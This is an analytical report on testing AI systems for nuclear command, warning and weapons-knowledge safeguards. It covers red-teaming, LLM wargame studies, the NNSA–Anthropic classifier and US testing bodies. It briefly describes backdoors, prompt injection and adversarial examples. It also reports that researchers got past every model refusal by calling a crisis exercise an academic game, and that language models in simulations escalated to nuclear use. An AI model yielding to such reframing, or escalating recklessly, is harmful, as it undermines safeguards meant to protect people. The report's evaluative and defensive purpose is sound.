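In red-teaming, experts act as the adversary to find faults that ordinary trials would almost never reveal. An attacker who poisons the training data or tampers with the code can plant a backdoor, which leaves the model working normally until a chosen signal appears. "Prompt injection" hides instructions in material that a language model reads, and "adversarial examples" are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. The memo proposes simulating the full range of known attacks and observing both the software and its operators. An attack that fools the model is a much smaller problem if the operators notice it.

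The fourth step therefore measures the crew and the tool as one system. The memo suggests testing operators when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. Testers could compare the crew alone, the tool alone and the two together, and include some wrong outputs to see how often the crew overrules them. They should also count the correct warnings the crew rejects, because distrust of a sound tool can skew decisions too, as Saltini and Pan (2024) point out in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that present AI systems could amplify leaders' blind spots in a crisis and overload them with information. Testing only the duty crew would miss these effects, so some trials also need people playing the commander and the president.

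Setting the pass mark for an attack-detection tool involves a political choice that engineers can't make. A more sensitive tool misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms. How many false alarms a government should accept to detect one more attack depends on which error it fears more and whether it plans to launch on warning. Testers should set the pass mark before the test, because an agency that has already paid for a tool will be tempted to decide that its score was good enough.

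Strictly speaking, test results no longer apply once the vendor updates the model. They also lose value if the model stays the same while the world changes, for instance when a rival fields a new missile. This problem is known as drift. The Federation of American Scientists wants a support tool to be tested, reviewed and authorised again before it moves into a more sensitive role. That rule would have applied at each stage of the gradual expansion of Long's imagined presidential tablet. However, it is expensive to follow and gives armed forces a reason to keep an old model unchanged for years, along with any security flaws that attackers discover in the meantime.

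### How much a clean record proves

A tool that gets through a thousand trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate well above zero. If the tool fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95 per cent confidence, the highest failure rate compatible with such a record is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent. When *p* is small, that value is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For a thousand trials, it is about 0.3 per cent.

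A thousand trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. To show that it is probably below one in a million, testers need about three million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, they need about 4.7 million in total.

Software alone could run three million trials in about five weeks at one second each. A crew running 20 exercises every day would need about 410 years. The best statistical evidence will therefore always be about the software without the crew, who are supposed to catch its mistakes.

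The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble the situations in which the tool will be used. Tests of AI for nuclear-related uses can easily break both assumptions. Three million slight variations on a hundred scripted attacks are closer to a hundred independent trials than to three million. An adversary will also look for the one input in a billion that makes the tool fail and use it on purpose, so a low failure rate on random inputs gives little protection against such an attack. Red-teaming has to cover that risk, but when a red team fails to break in, no formula can convert that result into a probability.

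### How far to trust an alarm

Nuclear attacks are so rare that even a tool with an excellent test record can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Nobody knows the real probability of an attack, but suppose it is 1 in 10 million on any given day. If the system detects 99.9 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm once in 100,000 days (about 274 years), about 99 per cent of its alarms will be false.

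Over 10 billion such days, there would be 1,000 attacks, and the system would detect 999 of them. It would also raise about 100,000 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its roughly 101,000 alarms would be real.

Adding a second sensor with the same error rates greatly increases the share of confirmed alarms that are real, if the two sensors' errors are independent and the crew treats an attack as confirmed only when both report it on the same day. Both sensors will give a false alarm on the same day about once in 10 billion days. Both will detect 998 of the 1,000 attacks, so 998 of 999 confirmed alarms are real. However, the system will miss two attacks in a thousand instead of one.

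The improvement disappears quickly when the sensors share a weakness. If just 1 in 100 of the events that cause a false alarm in the first sensor also causes one in the second, the 10 billion days contain about 1,000 joint false alarms, and a confirmed alarm is no more likely to be real than false.

| Illustrative case | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|
| One sensor | About 1% |
| Two sensors with independent errors | About 99.9% |
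| Two sensors, with 1 in 100 false alarms common to both | About 50% |
| Two sensors that the same events always fool | About 1% |
| One sensor, on a crisis day when the chance of attack is 1 in 1,000 | About 99% |

In 1983, Stanislav Petrov benefited from independent sensors, because the ground radar did not share the satellites' weakness. An AI tool that merges the two feeds could remove this independence. If one model interprets both, a fault in the model can produce a false attack on both, and the crew will see what looks like confirmation. A joint test should therefore count how often the channels fail together, which cannot be determined from their separate error rates. The safest design probably keeps at least one channel outside the model.

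The last row of the table shows why crises are so dangerous. When leaders already expect an attack, they have reason to believe the same alarm from the same sensor far more. This reasoning is correct if their estimate of the danger is sound, but that estimate could have come from a forged video or an alarmist AI briefing, and the alarm would then seem to confirm a baseless fear. False alarms may also become more common in a crisis because more aircraft and missiles are moving about, and an error rate measured in peacetime would not reflect that increase.

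### Language models in simulated crises

Academic researchers have run cheaper tests in which language models play leaders in an invented crisis. An earlier study from 2021, cited in Stanford HAI's brief *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, found that wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, whose work the brief summarises, then put off-the-shelf language models into wargames and reported in 2024 that several tended to escalate. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Kenneth Payne of King's College London, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

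Payne (2026) thought that such experiments could not show how reputation and learning affect a crisis, because they mostly asked for single decisions or used simple payoffs. In *AI Arms and Influence*, three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit, and the other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns.

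In every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions.

Payne uses the figure of 95 per cent, which made headlines, for two different findings. In 95 per cent of games, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. He also writes that 95 per cent of games saw tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with smaller weapons on military targets. Both can be true, since each is 20 of the 21 games. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports the second finding as at least one detonation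 in 20 matches, but Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts tactical use at about 75 per cent of games.

If Payne counted games by the highest number reached on his scale, his figure of 95 per cent, or 20 games, may overstate the share in which a nuclear weapon exploded. His category of tactical use includes every move at 450 or above, but two of those moves, at 850 and 950, are threats against cities or preparations for a strike and don't involve detonating a weapon. He records three occasions on which a state made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower option that a random "accident" in the simulation raised to the maximum.

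In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the tactical threshold 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it reached the threshold every time and won 75 per cent. A tester who had tried only the games without a deadline would have judged the model cautious. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different stories, so he can't fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the plot.

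### Objections to reading the games as forecasts

The rules rewarded escalation. After each turn, the side that had chosen the higher option gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats against cities counted for much less until someone had used a nuclear weapon, which gave players another reason to use one. The models could not see the numbers, but they saw the results of earlier turns. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, possibly because the models were playing to win and a concession usually lost territory.

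The prompts also encouraged nuclear use. According to one scenario, success required "decisive nuclear action" before the opponent could finish preparing its own strike. According to another, the nuclear taboo existed for good reason, but a leader facing national annihilation had to consider all options. A human player given those prompts might well use nuclear weapons too. Payne had no humans play the game, so nobody knows how they would have compared. He does answer part of this objection by pointing out that the three models behaved very differently under identical prompts, so the prompts alone can't explain the results.

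A LessWrong post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, questions how the simulation handled accidents. At nuclear levels, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of making each move more extreme, and it never made one milder. Such accidents happened in 86 per cent of games. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, presents that figure as how often the models exceeded what their own reasoning recommended, but the simulation had overridden their choices.

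Later games show that results depend heavily on the design. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected escalation because of the work by Rivera and Payne. In their own game, AI players ran two nuclear-armed states through a border crisis. There were some nuclear demonstrations but no war, which surprised League and Dawson, and they had to raise the stakes. The simulations described in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, most often ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining, and any nuclear use was usually limited. The 2026 experiment *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* fixed the first nine rounds of a crisis, varied only the language, and asked nine models for the tenth move. Several refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine chose a move when the researchers called it an academic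 game, so a refusal in one test is poor evidence of restraint in another.

These results do not show how often AI would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis. Payne's percentages come from 21 games with three models that newer ones have since overtaken, played under rules that reward boldness, so they describe his game rather than real crises. He says nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and he told Axios that his concern is their use in advising human strategists. Playing a president is also a different task from summarising intelligence for one, so testing a model on the first gives only indirect evidence about the second.

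The experiments are more useful for designing tests, because they show that testers should vary the deadline, language, stakes and wording, and should treat a model's good behaviour under one set of conditions as a result about those conditions only. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends the range of scenarios to proliferation and arms control. Tong Zhao of Princeton, whom Jacobs quotes, suggests that models may not understand "stakes" as people do. If he is right, a model could pass many scenarios for reasons unrelated to the consequences of a nuclear war, and then fail in a new one.

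### Two proposed frameworks

A memo from the Federation of American Scientists proposes which US institutions should assess AI for nuclear uses and act on the results. Strategic Command, two Pentagon policy offices, the military research agency DARPA and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, would write a common guide to assessing AI in nuclear command systems and stockpile maintenance. The guide would cover confabulation, human reliance on AI and information security. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply it with Strategic Command. That office and DARPA would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which endorses military requirements and approves trade-offs, so that officials consider AI risks when they decide what to build.

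The plan names the right bodies but doesn't set a standard that tools must meet to pass. Strategic Command would also help judge tools it wants to use. The digital office is a partial check, but it belongs to the same department as Strategic Command, and no outside body could refuse approval.

In 2024, the European Leadership Network, a think tank, published Alice Saltini's *AI and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications: P5 Perspectives*, which covers China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The US State Department's arms control bureau supported the report. The report lays the basis for a general-purpose assessment of any model a state is considering adding to its nuclear command system, and for a threshold beyond which states would observe a moratorium. In *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, Saltini later asked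 the European Union to promote such thresholds abroad and fund research on which uses are the most dangerous.

Saltini and Yanliang Pan later suggested a numerical limit on overall risk. States might promise, for instance, to keep the risk of an accidental launch below 1 in 10 million a year. The limit would cover both technological risks, such as a model's unreliability or opacity, and integration risks, which depend on where in the command system the model sits. The precedent is civil nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had by 1986 adopted a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation, and left operators some freedom in how to achieve such goals.

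Confirming a limit of 1 in 10 million a year by observation alone would take 30 million accident-free years under the 3/*n* rule. Saltini and Pan propose using event trees, which reactor engineers have used since the 1970s. An event tree starts with one fault and multiplies the chances that each successive safeguard fails. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI reports a non-existent attack once in ten years, the backup system fails to correct it 1 time in 100, the crew fails to catch it 1 time in 100, and the leadership launches in 1 of every 1,000 cases that get that far. The chance of a mistaken launch is then 1 in 100 million a year, a tenth of the limit. Testers could check either of the 1-in-100 figures with about 300 trials without a failure, which is feasible even with human crews.

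The weak point is the same as with the sensors. If the crew relaxes because the backup seems to confirm the attack, and misses half of the errors that reach it, the risk rises to 1 in 2 million, five times the limit. The estimate for the last branch is weaker still, because no experiment can establish how often real leaders would launch. Reactor engineers also have failure records for pumps and valves, and do not have to account for an intelligent enemy trying to make those parts fail. Saltini and Pan accept that such methods handle human and organisational factors poorly, and they would keep several layers of safeguards whatever the estimated risk. They add that even if states cannot quantify the risk, trying to do so will show how little a promise of human control guarantees on its own.

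That is a fair reason to do the analysis, but a weaker reason to put the final figure in an agreement. A government could choose convenient values for the branches of the event tree that nobody can test, and its rivals could not inspect the calculation without learning how its command system works. The event tree is more valuable inside each state, where officials can use it to find which safeguard matters most and which ones depend on each other. The Federation's plan would give the United States people to do that work, and they could use the ELN's thresholds to justify rejecting a tool.

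No government is publicly known to have adopted either framework, or any other testing regime specific to AI in nuclear command. The gap in US guidance that the 2025 workshop noted apparently remained in March 2026, when the Federation of American Scientists published its policy options. The NNSA leads some of the US government's tests of frontier models, but these assess nuclear and radiological risks from the models, not whether a model is fit for a warning centre. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons, but the declaration includes no test of whether a system meets that principle.

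Secret testing standards may exist, since a military that has used rule-based AI in early warning for years must have some way of accepting new software. But secret standards could not reassure other states that have never seen them. States also lack a common vocabulary for writing shared standards. SIPRI finds that governments have not settled what "human control" or "human in the loop" means, and two states that define these terms differently would count different outcomes as failures in the same test.

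## Sharing secret nuclear knowledge with AI companies

Most of what a state would contribute to a joint test of AI for nuclear command is secret by law, and AI companies have commercial reasons to guard their models. So far, governments and companies have worked around these obstacles mainly for a related problem, keeping chatbots from helping people build nuclear weapons.

### Why secrecy gets in the way

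In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts data on the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons. Most government information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but the Act covers nuclear weapons data from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. Lawyers call such data "born secret". A model that pieced together a restricted fact from public sources might therefore create a state secret on a company's servers. It is uncertain how far the rule reaches, because the government's best-known attempt to enforce it against a private publisher, in 1979, ended without a final ruling.

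When an AI company checks its own model for secret nuclear facts, its staff can't tell whether an answer is correct unless they know the secret, which they aren't supposed to know. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable models, says in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) that without realistic information about threats, developers struggle to trace the paths to harm, design tests for dangerous capabilities or decide how much risk is too much.

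Security clearances only partly solve this problem. A US clearance normally requires citizenship, a background investigation and a job that needs the information. AI companies recruit worldwide, and few of their researchers have such a job. An employee with a clearance can't explain the secret to colleagues who lack one. The employee can tell them to change the model but can't always say why, and engineers who don't know the reason may fix only the example they heard about, not the underlying fault.

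Governments also keep test results to themselves, so the public learns only fragments. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that, according to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), an AI tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An anonymous official gave a milder account in Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said that in a joint exercise between Anthropic and US intelligence agencies, the company's Mythos model identified certain weaknesses within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Outsiders cannot tell whether the AI broke into the systems or only found weaknesses, a difference that matters a great deal for nuclear command. They also cannot tell whether any of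 the systems had a nuclear role.

AI companies have secrets too. Their users' conversations are private, some of their models are unreleased, and their safeguards are easier to defeat once an attacker knows how they work. A government tester may ask to see all three.

### How NNSA and Anthropic worked together

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and the AI developer Anthropic have the best-documented arrangement for sharing nuclear secrets. It concerns the spread of weapons knowledge and shows how a government can turn secrets into something a company can use. It does not test AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and the published work did not place a model in a warning or launch system.

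In April 2024, NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether it would give out dangerous nuclear information. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Taking the model to the people who knew the secrets avoided much of the clearance problem. NNSA's experts could ask questions they could not have shared with Anthropic, and could recognise a correct answer.

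In October 2024, a White House memorandum on AI and national security gave NNSA, which is part of the Department of Energy, a formal mandate to lead such tests for the government, according to the department's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024). Neither that document nor the department's web page *AI* covers what came next, so the detailed account of the partnership is Anthropic's own.

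Anthropic says that after a year of red-teaming, NNSA drew up a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with Anthropic's team, so the company could learn which conversations should cause concern without learning everything that made them dangerous. Even a list like this hints at what the government considers important, which is a good reason not to publish it.

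Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, much as a spam filter sorts email. NNSA could not share secret material to test it, and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so they used invented test cases. Anthropic generated hundreds of these from example prompts supplied by NNSA (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle. Anthropic found the technical work less difficult than overcoming the differences between a security agency and a private company.

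### What the classifier's scores mean

Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the harmful test cases, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2 per cent of all cases correctly. These three figures also reveal roughly how the test was made up. All the errors were missed harmful cases. They amounted to 5.2 per cent of the harmful cases and 3.8 per cent of all cases, so about 73 per cent of the cases (3.8 divided by 5.2) must have been harmful. A test of 316 prompts, for example, would fit the published figures:

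| Inferred example | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 219 | 12 | 231 |
| Benign prompts | 0 | 85 | 85 |

If the test was about this size, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3.5 per cent, by the 3/*n* rule for 85 benign prompts with no errors. The detection rate is also uncertain, with a plausible range of about 91 to 97 per cent.

The overall accuracy of 96 per cent, which made the headlines, is the least useful of the three figures because it depends on the mix of harmful and benign prompts. With equal numbers of each, the same classifier would have scored 97.4 per cent. On real traffic, where harmful nuclear conversations are very rare, a program that never flagged anything would be well over 99 per cent accurate.

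Because harmful conversations are so rare, most flags will probably be wrong, as with missile warnings. Suppose 1 conversation in 100,000 is harmful and the classifier wrongly flags 1 benign conversation in 1,000. In 10 million conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 others. This is tolerable for a chatbot filter, because a wrong flag takes some of a reviewer's time and perhaps inconveniences a user, but a duty officer in a warning centre could not work with that ratio.

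The tests could overlook dangers that NNSA considered too secret to mention. Anthropic built the classifier from NNSA's list and generated the test prompts from NNSA's examples, so such a danger could be missing from both without lowering the classifier's score. Secrecy also makes this gap hard to fix, because NNSA's own experts might notice it but might not be free to say what it was.

### The classifier in use

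By August 2025 Anthropic was running the classifier experimentally on an undisclosed percentage of its traffic. That percentage matters as much as the detection rate. If a classifier catches 94.8 per cent of the harmful conversations it is run on, but is run on only a tenth of the traffic, it will catch fewer than 10 per cent of all harmful conversations.

The classifier raised some false alarms in real use. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged conversations that were only about those events. A second Anthropic tool, which summarises flagged conversations in groups, had the extra context to correctly identify them as harmless. Real conversations were often more ambiguous than the invented prompts, which had been either clearly concerning or clearly harmless.

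As evidence that the classifier caught harmful material, Anthropic reported that it had flagged deliberately worrying prompts from the company's own red team, who did not know it was running. This is better than a test they had prepared for, but they were still employees imitating an attacker. Anthropic published no detection or false-alarm rate for real conversations. Reviewers could estimate a false-alarm rate by reading what the classifier flags. Counting the harmful conversations it misses would be much harder, because somebody would have to search through everything it let pass.

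In early 2026, during a dispute over military use of Claude, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. The result of that review is not publicly known. The joint exercise with Mythos that became public in June shows that some security agencies had continued working with Anthropic or had resumed doing so.

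Anthropic can keep running the classifier without NNSA, but updating it would be harder because nobody else can tell the company whether the list still covers the right dangers or whether a new model knows things that the old one did not. The partnership is a fragile way to maintain the safeguard because it depends on one company's good standing with one administration.

### What would be harder for nuclear command

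Parts of the method could apply to NC3. A weapons laboratory or a military command could run a company's model on secret data inside its own building, describe the failures to the company in general terms, and supply invented scenarios that reproduce them. The company could use these scenarios to correct the model, then send it back for another secret trial.

The information needed to build warning software would be harder to sanitize. NNSA could give Anthropic a list of subjects to watch for, but a developer of warning software needs to know what the data look like, including the noise in a radar feed and the pattern of readings just before a false alarm. The details a censor would remove may be the ones that cause a model to fail.

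The armed forces might also reasonably classify test results more strictly than the data used in the tests, because a list of situations in which a warning tool fails could show an enemy how to fool it. The developer, who most needs the details of the failures, could then learn only that the model had failed.

The classifier could miss one harmful conversation in twenty and still be useful, because it was not the only barrier. Someone who gets past it still has no nuclear material. In a warning centre, the other barriers are the crew and the remaining sensors, and a faulty tool could weaken those too.

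### The US testing centre and its taskforce

The US government also has a general channel to AI companies through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In November 2024 the institute set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), whose remit includes nuclear and radiological security. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

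This design lets a company deal with a civilian office, which brings in experts with clearances when a test needs them. In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies often gave it versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers could see capabilities that the safeguards would normally block. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

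NIST did not break down the 40 evaluations by subject. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says CAISI focuses on cyber, biological and chemical risks, which suggests that nuclear questions remain mostly with NNSA. Nothing published about the agreements indicates that CAISI has tested a model for use in a warning centre.

An executive order of June 2026 gave the intelligence community a larger role. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers may voluntarily give the government access to them for up to 30 days before wider release. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* notes that officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A company could therefore volunteer its model and never learn exactly what worried the testers. A company that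 expects to get nothing back has less reason to take part.

The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* shows that it was still producing guidance with the NSA in October 2026. By November, though, it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the centre's findings pass through the White House, a company in dispute with the president may hesitate to hand over an unreleased model without safeguards, and outsiders may wonder whether a good result was a political favour.

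### Laboratories and the British institute

Besides testing models occasionally, national laboratories can install them for their own staff. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would put one of its models on Los Alamos's Venado supercomputer for scientists at the three US weapons laboratories, and that OpenAI researchers with clearances would advise on nuclear security uses. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic's work with NNSA was partly meant to find safe ways to deploy Claude in top secret settings. Anthropic has also said it hopes to expand its arrangements with the Energy Department, and imagines Claude drawing on fifty years of the department's research.

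Once a model is installed, scientists with clearances can see how it behaves on real nuclear problems over months rather than in a short trial. The developer may learn little from this, because it cannot monitor use on a closed network as it does with ordinary customers, and scientists can report a failure only if they can describe it without revealing the secret information that caused it. Weapons research is also among the less risky uses of AI in a nuclear enterprise, so a good record at Los Alamos would be weak evidence of how a model would perform in missile warning.

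Information also moves from companies to governments. Anthropic gave red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, direct access to the scores that its safeguard classifiers assigned to their attacks. The scores show testers how close an attack came to getting through, which a simple "blocked" or "allowed" does not, so they can adjust the attack and try again. Anthropic was in daily contact with the testers at critical stages. The same scores would help a real attacker, so the company was trusting two governments with information that could help defeat its safeguards.

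That work concerned safeguards against misuse, not nuclear command. The institute is part of Britain's science ministry, so to assess a tool for British nuclear forces it would need the Ministry of Defence to provide the secret information and the crews, much as CAISI needs NNSA.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Companies can also share what they learn with each other. Anthropic promised to pass its approach to the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar classifiers with NNSA. The Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* aims to build a common understanding of threats, tests and safeguards. Its January 2026 research update mentions classifiers as a possible safeguard but does not report that any other company has copied Anthropic's.

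In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum held workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, where experts warned at the outset that progress would be difficult without deep nuclear expertise and highly classified information. The Forum therefore focused on the security of civilian facilities and materials. The experts identified theft of nuclear material and sabotage of a plant as the worst outcomes, and said AI might help an attacker combine scattered public information, plan the attack and deceive staff. The Forum explicitly excluded the risks of AI systems used inside nuclear facilities, and the work did not cover nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

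This was a practical choice, and people without clearances can now discuss the subject. But secrecy determined what was researched, and the companies' main joint effort on nuclear risk does not cover the command systems where an AI error could do the most harm.

The Forum also questions the value of the classifier, arguing that the main obstacle to building a bomb is getting the material, not the knowledge, so it may make more sense to test the defences of nuclear sites than the capabilities of AI models. This seems right for a terrorist group but is less convincing for a government that already has material or can make it, since technical help might save it time. Because the classifier costs much less than guarding a nuclear site, it makes sense to use it and test site defences too, while expecting less from the classifier.

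### What outsiders can no longer check

Secrecy has a real benefit when testing how much a model knows about nuclear weapons. Only people who know the secrets can grade the model's answers, and a public test would require publishing the correct ones, which would cause the harm the test was meant to prevent.

The drawback is that the two bodies that built the classifier also judged it, and both wanted it to work. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select, and proposes a body to accredit and fund independent evaluators. Government testers are an exception, because a company does not choose NNSA the way it chooses a consultant. But if they keep their results secret, the public is not much better off.

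Much of the NNSA case does not need to be secret. Any university could write a thousand innocent questions about reactors, cancer treatment and arms control, and count how many the classifier flags. That would test the claim of zero false positives far better than 85 prompts could. Anthropic could also publish the size and mix of its test and the share of flags on real conversations that turned out to be wrong. Only testing for missed harmful conversations requires a clearance.

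Excluding academics would do more harm in work on NC3 than in work on classifiers for weapons knowledge. Laboratory scientists know more about weapons than almost anyone outside the laboratories, so a classifier that academics can't check would lack independent review but probably not much expertise. But research on how tired people rely on machines, and on how past false alarms unfolded, comes largely from universities. A secret trial of a warning tool without those researchers could be badly designed, and nobody outside the trial would know.

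Giving security clearances to some academics is a partial answer, and it has been done before. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the US government, reviewed the weapons laboratories' estimates of how long the plutonium cores of warheads last, and an unclassified summary appeared in 2006. A similar panel could examine secret tests of AI and publish the number of trials, the error rates and any disagreements with the testers, while keeping the prompts and sensor data secret. The government would still choose the panel's members and decide what it could publish, so its reports would be most valuable when they included something the government would have preferred to leave out.

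## Contracts and the limits they set on military use

Even when tests show that an AI tool works, someone must decide what the armed forces may do with it. In 2026 the US government and Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, fought publicly over that decision. According to the federal appeals court in Washington, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026), the Pentagon excluded Anthropic's Claude from its supply chain after the company refused to relax contractual prohibitions on how the military could use it. The Trump administration calls the Pentagon the Department of War. The disputed uses were mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but a company that supplied AI for missile warning would face the same kind of contract.

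### Five kinds of limit

A limit on military AI can come from a law, a military policy, a contract, a company's usage policy or the model itself.

| Limit | Who can change it | Who can check compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Courts, if someone can bring a case, and congressional committees |
| Military policy | The president or the defence secretary | The department itself, and Congress as far as officials inform it |
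| Contract terms | The government and the supplier, by agreement | Each side, as far as it can see how the military uses the product |
| Company usage policy | The company, though the customer has to accept it | On a classified network, mostly the military |
| Technical restrictions | The company, by training a new model, which the military can decline to install | Anyone who can test the model |

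The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives undisputed evidence of how safeguards and usage policies worked for Claude. The commercial version has three protections: training that shapes the model's behaviour, safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the version for national security users, the monitoring safeguard records risk scores but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The usage policy for the Pentagon was therefore "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and no direct view of how the Pentagon used the model.

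A supplier's ban is hardest to check where the work is most secret. Nuclear command is among the most secret work a military does, so a supplier that banned some nuclear use would have to rely almost entirely on the military's assurance that it was complying.

Technical restrictions don't depend on anyone keeping a promise, but they are crude. In the crisis experiment with nine language models, the researchers got past every refusal by calling the exercise an academic game. A model that complies with such a request might also refuse a legitimate planning exercise because of one alarming phrase.

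### The January strategy and the law behind it

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the Pentagon's AI strategy on 9 January 2026. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract through which the department buys AI services. A supplier that signs such a contract gives up its say over particular uses. The remaining limits are the laws Congress has passed and the department's own rules, which the department can change without asking the supplier.

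For nuclear weapons, those limits leave a large gap. Congress's 2025 declaration on "positive human actions" applies only once the president has decided on nuclear use, so it doesn't cover the warning the president receives beforehand or the advice on how to respond. Under that declaration alone, "any lawful use" would include using a language model to recommend a nuclear strike to the president. The human-in-the-loop promise in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review covers more, but a later administration can replace a posture review without a vote in Congress.

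### How the negotiations broke down

The Pentagon had been satisfied with Anthropic. Its counterintelligence agency gave the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 its digital office signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic was also the first frontier AI company to deploy models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic's usage policy allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

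In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to its department-wide AI platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December to March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged drafts with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude could not carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. He wrote that he based his proposals on knowledge of how the models fail, and that he was not second-guessing how the Pentagon conducted operations.

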